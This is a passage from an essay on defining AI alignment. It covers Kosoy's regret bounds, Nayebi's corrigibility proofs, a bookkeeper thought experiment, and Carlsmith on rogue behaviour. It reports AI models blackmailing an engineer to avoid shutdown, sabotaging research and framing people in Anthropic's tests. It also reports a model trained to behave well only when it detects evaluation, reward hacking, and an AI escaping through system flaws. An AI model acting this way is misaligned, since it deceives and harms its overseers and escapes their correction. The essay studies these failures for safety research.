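regret = Σ P(h) × (score of the best policy for h − score of the algorithm in h).

Suppose A can keep H's accounts by one of two methods. One is accurate and earns 1 point a day, the other earns nothing, and each is equally likely to be the accurate one. A tries a method on the first day and switches if it fails. Half the time A starts with the wrong method and misses 1 point, so its expected regret is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 points, however many days it works.

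Suppose the bad method also permanently destroys the accounts. If A picks the wrong one, it earns nothing on later days, so its regret over T days is ½ × T. No algorithm can do better by guessing, and waiting forever is worse. Kosoy calls such an irreversible disaster a *trap*. Most proofs about learning algorithms either assume there are no traps or let the algorithm start again.

Kosoy's solution is to let A hand control to H. If H knows which method is safe, A can watch H work on the first day and then do the same. The proof assumes that H avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. Shah pointed out that any guarantee of this kind has to assume that the user or the system already knows about the traps.

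### Doing no worse than H alone

Kosoy's *Hippocratic principle*, named after the doctors' oath, is one requirement that a regret bound could help to satisfy. An AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, judging by the user's own beliefs. In symbols, that is roughly

E_H[result if A helps] ≥ E_H[result if H carries on alone],

where E_H is the expected value according to H. Kosoy argues that someone who already has such an AI has no reason to wait for a better design. Designing a better one is among the things H might do alone, and the AI's help is at least as good as that.

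Byrnes describes an algorithm that Kosoy proposed for meeting this requirement. H and A share a keyboard and take turns to use it:

1. H regularly reports how likely success and failure are over the next hour, day and month, assuming no more help from A.
2. A hands control to H and learns what H tends to do, and which actions later make H more optimistic.
3. A imagines, say, five things that H might plausibly do in the next hour.
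4. A finds the one that would leave H most optimistic about succeeding. It carries this out only if doing so should give H a better chance than leaving H in control.

The third step is a form of quantilising, which limits how far A can depart from what H would do. If H has at most a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour, the chance that at least one of five samples contains a trap is at most about 5%. Even if A always mistook a trap for the best option, it couldn't raise the risk above that.

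Suppose H would have a 40% chance of succeeding alone. If A's choice leads to a trap 5% of the time and otherwise to a 50% chance of success, H's overall chance is 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%, so A should take over. If the chance of success outside the trap is only 42%, the overall chance is 39.9%, so A should leave H in control.

The guarantee is modest because H may still fail and the principle doesn't require A to find the best plan. It also depends on H's judgement of near-term dangers. If H estimates the risk of a trap at 1% when it is actually 10%, the limit for five samples rises from about 5% to 41%.

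The principle compares two results, regardless of A's motives. A system that cared only about paperclips could satisfy it as long as its help left H no worse off. The apple-buyer could mean well and still violate it, because H would have bought oranges.

### What the prior has to rule out

Kosoy's answer to the problem of Alpha and Beta relies on the prior. The right prior would guarantee that some actions are safe in the short term, such as doing nothing and asking the user suitably restricted questions. Alpha's hypotheses would then exclude Beta's story about a simulation, so Beta couldn't use it to make Alpha act without consulting the user.

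Shah objected that a system trying to help would be just as safe with the same prior. Kosoy agreed, but said this shows that intent alignment isn't sufficient and that the safety comes entirely from the prior. Shah replied that the same is true of her approach. He seems to be right, though her approach has the advantage that a proof requires her to write down what the prior must exclude. She leaves it to fields such as physics, cognitive science and experimental machine learning to establish whether the assumptions are realistic.

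Shah doubted that people would think of everything the assumptions should include. He imagined engineers who prove that a bridge is safe without considering resonance, the build-up of movement when small pushes come at the right rhythm. Kosoy answered that they wouldn't need to think of it, because resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion. A proof that the bridge withstands all forces within certain limits of size and rhythm would cover resonance, though the engineers would still have to get those limits right.

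Standard Bayesian guarantees assume that the prior includes the true hypothesis. This assumption is certainly false for real systems, because a complete hypothesis about the world would have to describe the computer that A runs on, including the hypothesis itself. Kosoy and Alex Appel therefore developed *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis can leave some matters open. For example, a hypothesis about an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s might be that every odd-numbered digit is 0, with no prediction about the others. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the odd-numbered digits are 0.

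Byrnes suspects that proving a regret bound will require addressing what the algorithm is trying to do. Kosoy can argue that A won't seize its own off-switch because this would earn a bad score, which the regret bound rules out. Byrnes finds this too easy, because he expects that an algorithm as capable as a person will have to plan how to improve its own understanding of the world, and such an algorithm could end up pursuing something other than its score. Anyone who wanted to prove a regret bound for it would first have to show that this won't happen.

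Kosoy compares her method to cryptography, where a proof can protect a message against every possible attack without listing them all. She also rejects the objection that her framework can't account for misdirected planning, which she says would appear as malign hypotheses in the prior. This expresses the problem mathematically, but someone still has to keep those hypotheses from taking control. The bound covers only A's intended outputs. Kosoy treats the risk of A escaping through a flaw in its operating system as a separate problem, and suggests running A in encrypted form, which is currently very slow.

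Kosoy has since worked on another proposal, *computational superimitation*. She hopes people will eventually build a superintelligent system based on it or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have extensively checked its assumptions.

### Alignment as agreement

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how much communication alignment requires. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats people and AI systems as agents who exchange messages and update their beliefs until they roughly agree. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calls the condition ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement:

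- M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty;
- N is the number of agents, including people;
- ε is how far apart their expectations may remain;
- δ is the greatest allowed probability that they fail to get that close.

A further number, D, counts the states that the task can be in. For H and A, the condition is that for every objective f,

|A's expected value of f − H's expected value of f| ≤ ε,

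with probability at least 1 − δ. The agents needn't start with the same prior.

Nayebi's main result is that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This holds even if they are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and use the best possible system of messages. The terms can be explained with a rough count. Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and in the worst case every pair of agents has to communicate something like one such number for every objective. For H and A with three objectives, that is about 20 bits. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so with the same three objectives they would need about 900 bits.

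Both numbers are tiny, since 900 bits is about one sentence of text. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives is enormous. In Nayebi's extreme case, there is a separate objective for every state of the world, and a task with 40 independent yes-or-no features has 2⁴⁰ states (about 1.1 trillion). He concludes that aligning a system with "all human values" is intractable, but expects many practical systems, such as coding assistants, to need only a few objectives.

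One reader suggested that a language model may already have absorbed most of the necessary information from its training text, so people would only have to point to the right part of it. Nayebi replied that the bits still have to come from somewhere. That defends the theorem, but the reader's point was that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, which the theorem doesn't address.

Large state spaces are a bigger problem in Nayebi's other results. With some natural restrictions on how the agents communicate, the resources required are at least proportional to D as well. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, they can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. In his December 2025 post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi infers that reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable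 in large state spaces. He attributes this to the resources needed to cover every rare case and says it doesn't require the models to be adversarial.

Intent has almost no role in this framework. *Barriers and Pathways* allows for agents who obscure their intent, but it represents this as noise in their messages, and it builds in an incentive for the human to collaborate. Nayebi also describes limits on the agents' memory, rationality and ability to model one another as sufficient conditions for "inner alignment" in his setting. These conditions help the agents reach agreement, but agreement doesn't determine what they will do afterwards.

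The framework defines alignment by matching expectations instead of by what an agent is trying to do, so it relies on agents to act on what they have agreed. Suppose H and A agree to within 1% on how bad it would be to delete the accounts. A saboteur could use this estimate to choose what to destroy, just as a helper would use it to protect the accounts. Nayebi counts assistance games as a special case of agreement, but the shared payoff in those games already rules out a saboteur.

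### Five objectives in order

Since aligning A with everything H values may cost too much, Nayebi recommends a small set of objectives that most people could accept. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives A five, in order of priority:

1. defer to H by waiting for approval;
2. preserve H's access to the off-switch;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large or irreversible effects;
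5. do the task.

Each objective has a limited range and a much greater weight than those below it. Ignoring the middle three objectives, suppose that A can earn at most 1 point from the task and loses 100 for acting without H's approval. A could never gain enough from the task to make up for that loss. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy is corrigible in the *off-switch game*, a model in which a person can turn a machine off and each may know things the other doesn't. He extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps.

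Another reader worried that an agent with such strict priorities would think only about the first priority, because in an uncertain world some action would always make deference slightly more likely. Nayebi answered that the first four objectives are tests of a single step. The agent can pass the first just by waiting, so it has nothing more to gain there and can move on to the rest. The reader accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that looked only one step ahead on those four.

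The proof concerns a system that already optimises these five objectives. Nayebi allows for some error in how well A has learned them and how well it plans, and shows that the chance of failure grows only in proportion to these errors. This is reassuring if A's objectives are nearly right, but much less so if training has given A a different goal altogether.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever do something catastrophic. An efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps, but H would have to keep repeating it for as long as A was in use.

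## What is lost when a framework leaves trying out?

A definition of alignment that ignores A's motives classifies any two systems that differ only in their motives the same way. H loses something by using this definition only if such systems exist and H would want to treat them differently. An example with four imaginary bookkeepers shows when H would lose something. Each keeps H's accounts for 1,000 days, and every day of correct accounts is worth 1 point.

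- The *unlucky* bookkeeper is trying to help and does as well as anyone could. It pays a forged invoice that nobody could have told from a real one, and H loses a lot of money.
- The *box-ticking* bookkeeper wants only to make an auditing program show a green light, and never thinks about H. So far, the only way to get the green light has been to keep correct accounts.
- The *hired* bookkeeper is the paperclip-maker, which keeps perfect accounts for as long as H pays it. A system that works only while H is watching is in much the same position.
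- The *weak* bookkeeper wants to help but gets the accounts wrong one day in five.

A bookkeeper meets an outcome condition if H gets what H wants. It meets a regret condition like Kosoy's if its expected regret is within some limit. Suppose the limit is 20 points, and the prior gives a 10% chance that H will stop paying after 900 days. If H stopped paying, the hired bookkeeper would do nothing for the last 100 days, so its expected regret is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. The weak bookkeeper's is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 points. The other two have no expected regret, because even the best policy would have paid the forged invoice, and the box-ticker keeps correct accounts under every hypothesis in the prior.

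| Bookkeeper | Outcome condition | Regret condition (at most 20) | Intent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky: honest mistake, bad result | Fail | Pass (0) | Pass |
| Box-ticking: good result, other aims | Pass | Pass (0) | Fail |
| Hired: serves H only while paid or watched | Pass, while H pays | Pass (10) | Pass, but only as a means |
| Weak: means well | Fail | Fail (200) | Pass |

The outcome condition doesn't distinguish the unlucky bookkeeper from the weak one, although H should keep the unlucky one and replace or retrain the weak one. The intent condition doesn't either, because both bookkeepers are trying to help. Only the regret condition distinguishes them, which is an advantage for anyone choosing a bookkeeper.

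However, the regret condition treats the unlucky bookkeeper and the box-ticker alike, even though the box-ticker would presumably start falsifying accounts if a software update let false ones get the green light. The intent condition separates these two. It doesn't separate the hired bookkeeper from the unlucky one, because both are trying to do what H wants, a problem that Barnett's objection to Christiano's definition illustrates. To do so, it would have to require that A serve H for H's sake.

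The regret condition can also detect the danger of a hired bookkeeper if someone has thought of it. Suppose that, once the wages stopped, the bookkeeper would empty H's bank account, and H would lose 5,000 points on top of the lost work. The bookkeeper's regret is then 0.1 × 5,100 = 510, and it fails the condition. But if the prior contains no hypothesis in which the wages stop, its regret is 0 and it passes.

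### What to fix

One argument for keeping motives in the definition is that error and ill will need different fixes. A saboteur that tries to ruin H's accounts but succeeds only one day in five has a regret of 200 points, the same as the weak bookkeeper's. If an engineer makes both perfectly competent, the bookkeeper's regret falls to 0 and the saboteur's rises to 1,000.

Similarly, in the replays of real incidents, better information made Claude Opus 4.7 attack much less often but did not stop Claude Mythos 5. A count of attacks would not have shown which model required better information and which required a different fix.

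A defender of regret bounds can reply that engineers could discover this without the word "trying", by measuring how A's regret changes as its skill or information improves. If regret falls, the problem was error, and if it rises, H should worry. This reply seems largely right, but it means that a single bound on A's regret is not enough. It also comes close to defining trying by what a system would do if it were more able, which behavioural definitions of trying also attempt.

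The machine learning researcher David Krueger had a related difficulty when trying to separate several meanings of "alignment". He took a system's *terminal values*, the things it wants for their own sake, to be something like a reward function, so programmers who give an AI its reward function would know its terminal values. A critic asked whether people terminally value reproduction, and what would follow if someone ran a learning algorithm with genetic fitness as its reward. The critic added that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, seemed to think most of the difficulty of alignment lies in getting from a system that explicitly has some goal to one that is actually trying to achieve it.

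The replies treated this gap as mainly a lack of ability. If a system optimises the right reward badly and other optimisers arise inside it, one can call that a capability failure outside the alignment problem. If they arise even though the system optimises the right reward well, people should accept the result as the best possible. On this view, MIRI wanted to learn how to build agents that properly pursue consequences, which nobody yet knew how to do.

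But calling the gap a lack of ability suggests that a more able system would have a smaller gap. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample, since more skill at jumping and dodging would only have taken it past the coin faster. Counting pursuit of the given goal as an ability would make competence include what Christiano meant by motive. Somebody would still have to close the gap, which an assistance game assumes doesn't exist.

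### Situations nobody has tested

A motive is also supposed to help H predict what A will do in new situations. If H knows that A cares about honest accounts, H can expect A to resist a kind of fraud neither has seen before. A record of good behaviour doesn't support that prediction unless something connects the old cases to the new one.

A strong enough guarantee about A's behaviour would cover new situations too. If A would serve H in every possible situation, H would have nothing to fear from A's motives. But such a guarantee is hard to establish, because a proof covers only the situations its assumptions allow, as the example of the hired bookkeeper showed, and testing also has a limit.

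*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this limit formally. A system's policy may depend on the conversation so far and on any clue correlated with being tested, such as the style of the questions. Two hypotheses about the system are *indistinguishable* under a set of tests if they give the same probability to every possible set of results. No analysis of the results can then show which hypothesis is true, even if the two predict very different behaviour elsewhere. So when a system can react to being tested, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to the class of systems that pass them. That class may include both a bookkeeper that is always honest and one that is honest only when it detects an audit.

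To show that a language model can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to comply with a rule whenever its prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. It complied perfectly in those cases, but less reliably when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The theorem applies whether a system is deceiving its testers or has merely learned habits that depend on how tests look.

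Anyone who prefers a condition on motives faces the same problem. If tests can't show how A will behave when H isn't watching, they can't show that A has a motive to behave well then. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* distinguishes getting language models to do what people want from getting them to *want* to do it. It separates both from "the assurance problem" of telling whether anyone has succeeded, which it says may be much harder than alignment itself. It compares training an AI to giving a dog treats for doing tricks, and says that developers who call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them.

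A motive that nobody can define or check guarantees nothing, but H can still treat it as a hypothesis and see whether it predicts A's behaviour better than rival hypotheses do. Santos-Grueiro doesn't say that tests are uninformative, and suggests that information about a system's internal workings could help narrow the possibilities.

### What Claude learned from giving advice

If motives help predict how a system will behave in new situations, training that changes its motives should affect its behaviour far from the training examples, while training that only adds habits should have narrower effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that bear on this prediction.

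The researchers wanted to stop a kind of misbehaviour seen in fictional tests, where an AI agent could get what it wanted by doing something plainly wrong. In one test, the agent learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer. In the other tests, the agent could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, older models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

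As an obvious remedy, the researchers generated thousands of scenarios like the tests and trained the model only on responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. In a second version, they gave the model extra instructions for writing the training responses, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses discussed the assistant's ethical obligations more, though the assistant made the same decision in both versions.

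In another set of training data, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, usually because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant only gave advice and had no tools.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
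| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of that kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from training on the test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on the test-like data hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like scenarios. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

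This matters to H even if nobody ever defines a motive. Training on cases like the test made the test worse at detecting misbehaviour without removing much of the misbehaviour. This seems to be an example of what Jha and colleagues warn about, that a measure can promote alignment in one sense while being counterproductive in another.

The success of the advice data surprised the researchers, so they had not predicted it from the model's motives. But they then guessed that the data had worked by teaching ethical reasoning instead of correct answers. If so, they expected that training a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, would also help. They combined these documents with stories about AIs behaving well, few of which involved blackmail, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement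 learning. The researchers had therefore used their guess to predict correctly that a very different kind of training would help.

### Why that isn't proof of a motive

The results of the constitution experiment had other possible explanations. Kutasov and colleagues also thought that Sonnet 4 might be treating the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs usually do in science fiction. Stories about kinder AIs would then change what the model expected an AI to do, whether or not it came to care about anything. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. A settled aversion to sabotage shouldn't have depended much on the AI's name.

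*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a more general account of this kind, in which language models learn to simulate many personas from their initial training text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. One could say the assistant persona has motives, as a character in a novel does. But H would also need to know when the model might switch personas. In Anthropic's experiments, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

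The quality of the writing also mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, training on the advice left the rate of misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. This is evidence against the idea that training on any conversation about ethics is enough. But rewriting can change the reasons, the tone and the recommendation at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes reduced misbehaviour.

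A broad habit could also explain the results. After training on the advice data, one model considered blackmailing the engineer, rejected it as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. It may have cared about acting well, or it may have learned to list the options whenever a situation looks ethically difficult and pick the most cautious. An experimenter could separate these explanations with a case where caution is the wrong choice. Suppose H has already approved an urgent payment and will lose the house if A stops to ask again. A model that cared about H would make the payment without asking.

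Wide generalisation isn't enough to establish a motive. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models to reason about whatever principles they receive at the time of use. On principles absent from the training data, judges preferred the trained models' responses in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that simply had the principles in their instructions, and in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with models prompted to reflect. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles. But following unfamiliar principles is a skill, and a system could have it without caring whether the principles are good for H.

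Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Lindsey's remark that alignment training often generalises poorly is another reason for caution. The experiments support a limited version of the claim about prediction, namely that what a model learns about the reasons for good conduct can affect its behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. They don't show that the model acts for those reasons.

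### Small errors in the specification

Shah argued that an assistant with slightly wrong motives will do less damage than a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function. If so, a framework that specifies only what to optimise is less tolerant of error.

A defender of such a framework can reply that a system can tolerate a wrong specification without having good motives. Quantilizers and Kosoy's shared keyboard both limit the resulting harm, whatever A is trying to do. This tolerance reduces performance somewhat, but a cautious assistant also performs somewhat worse when it stops to ask.

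Having a motive doesn't guarantee that a system's small errors will be harmless either. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system with slightly wrong long-term aims could create a world of almost no value to humans if it pursued them hard enough. He adds that the usual argument for expecting AI takeover applies about as strongly to a system with exactly the right long-term aims, since power would help it achieve those too. Whether small errors are dangerous therefore depends on the kind of motive a system has.

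### Motives that rule actions out

Carlsmith's view lies between requiring A to want what H wants and ignoring A's motives. He argues that the motives that matter most for safety are those that make an AI reject options for *rogue behaviour*, such as resisting shutdown or taking power from humans. These motives apply to the AI's actions, not to long-term results. For example, an AI motivated not to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it will tell, so it might refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

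Carlsmith thinks instruction-following should work the same way. A should ask whether an action follows H's instructions, even when obeying now means H will shut it down, so it can't obey later. A may still pursue a distant goal, such as making money over ten years, but only because that is what it was instructed to do.

Errors in motives of this kind may matter less. Carlsmith imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agreed with honesty throughout its training. The second AI might be dishonest in some strange cases, but it needn't be dishonest in the cases that matter. He compares this to an image classifier, which can recognise cats reliably enough to be useful even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. A system that searched for the most catlike image possible would depend far more on the exact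 concept.

Some invented numbers show the strength of this argument and its main weakness. Suppose there are 1,000 ways for A to raise money for H, and A mistakes 10 frauds among them for honest options because its concept of honesty is slightly wrong. If A picks three ways at random and discards any that seem dishonest, there is about a 3% chance that the three include one of these frauds. If A instead searches all 1,000 for the most profitable way that seems honest, and fraud pays best, it will always choose one of the 10. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An AI with a strong long-term goal may find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover.

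Scruples also need the right weight. If A loses w points whenever it does something rogue, it could choose the action with the highest value of

(expected gain) − w × (probability that the action is rogue).

With a penalty of w = 100, A would turn down a theft worth 50 points but commit one worth 500. With w = 1,000, it would refuse to pay an ordinary bill, even if paying were worth 1 point, if there were a 1% chance that paying counted as rogue, because the expected penalty would be 10 points. Carlsmith therefore doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, especially if people also restrict the systems' options, but he thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

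This narrower requirement is easier to formalise in one respect, because it needs only a list of the actions that A must reject, not a description of everything H wants. Nayebi's tests of a single step, such as whether A has waited for approval, are examples of what the list might include. The list is still hard to define because the same action can be innocent or rogue depending on its consequences. For example, copying a file might be a routine backup or the first step in an AI's escape.

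The requirement fits less well with the existing measures of trying. MEG scores a system against one utility function for the whole task, and a function that simply counts lies can't predict the behavior of an AI that refuses to tell one lie to prevent five. Carlsmith suggests that such an AI could have a utility function that changes at each step, so that it always cares about not lying *now*. But this makes utility depend on the system's own actions, which again allows trivial goals like the twitching robot's. A researcher could permit only a short list of meaningful properties, such as whether a statement is a lie, but someone would have to decide which properties belong on the list.

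The word "motive" also remains undefined. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's *inhibition*, its aversion to going rogue, from its *failure aversion*, its wish to avoid the bad consequences of trying and failing. A bookkeeper that would never steal and one that expects to be caught both leave H's money alone. To tell them apart, H would have to make a theft look easy and undetectable while making sure it was neither, and a bookkeeper that saw through the trick would behave well whatever its motives.
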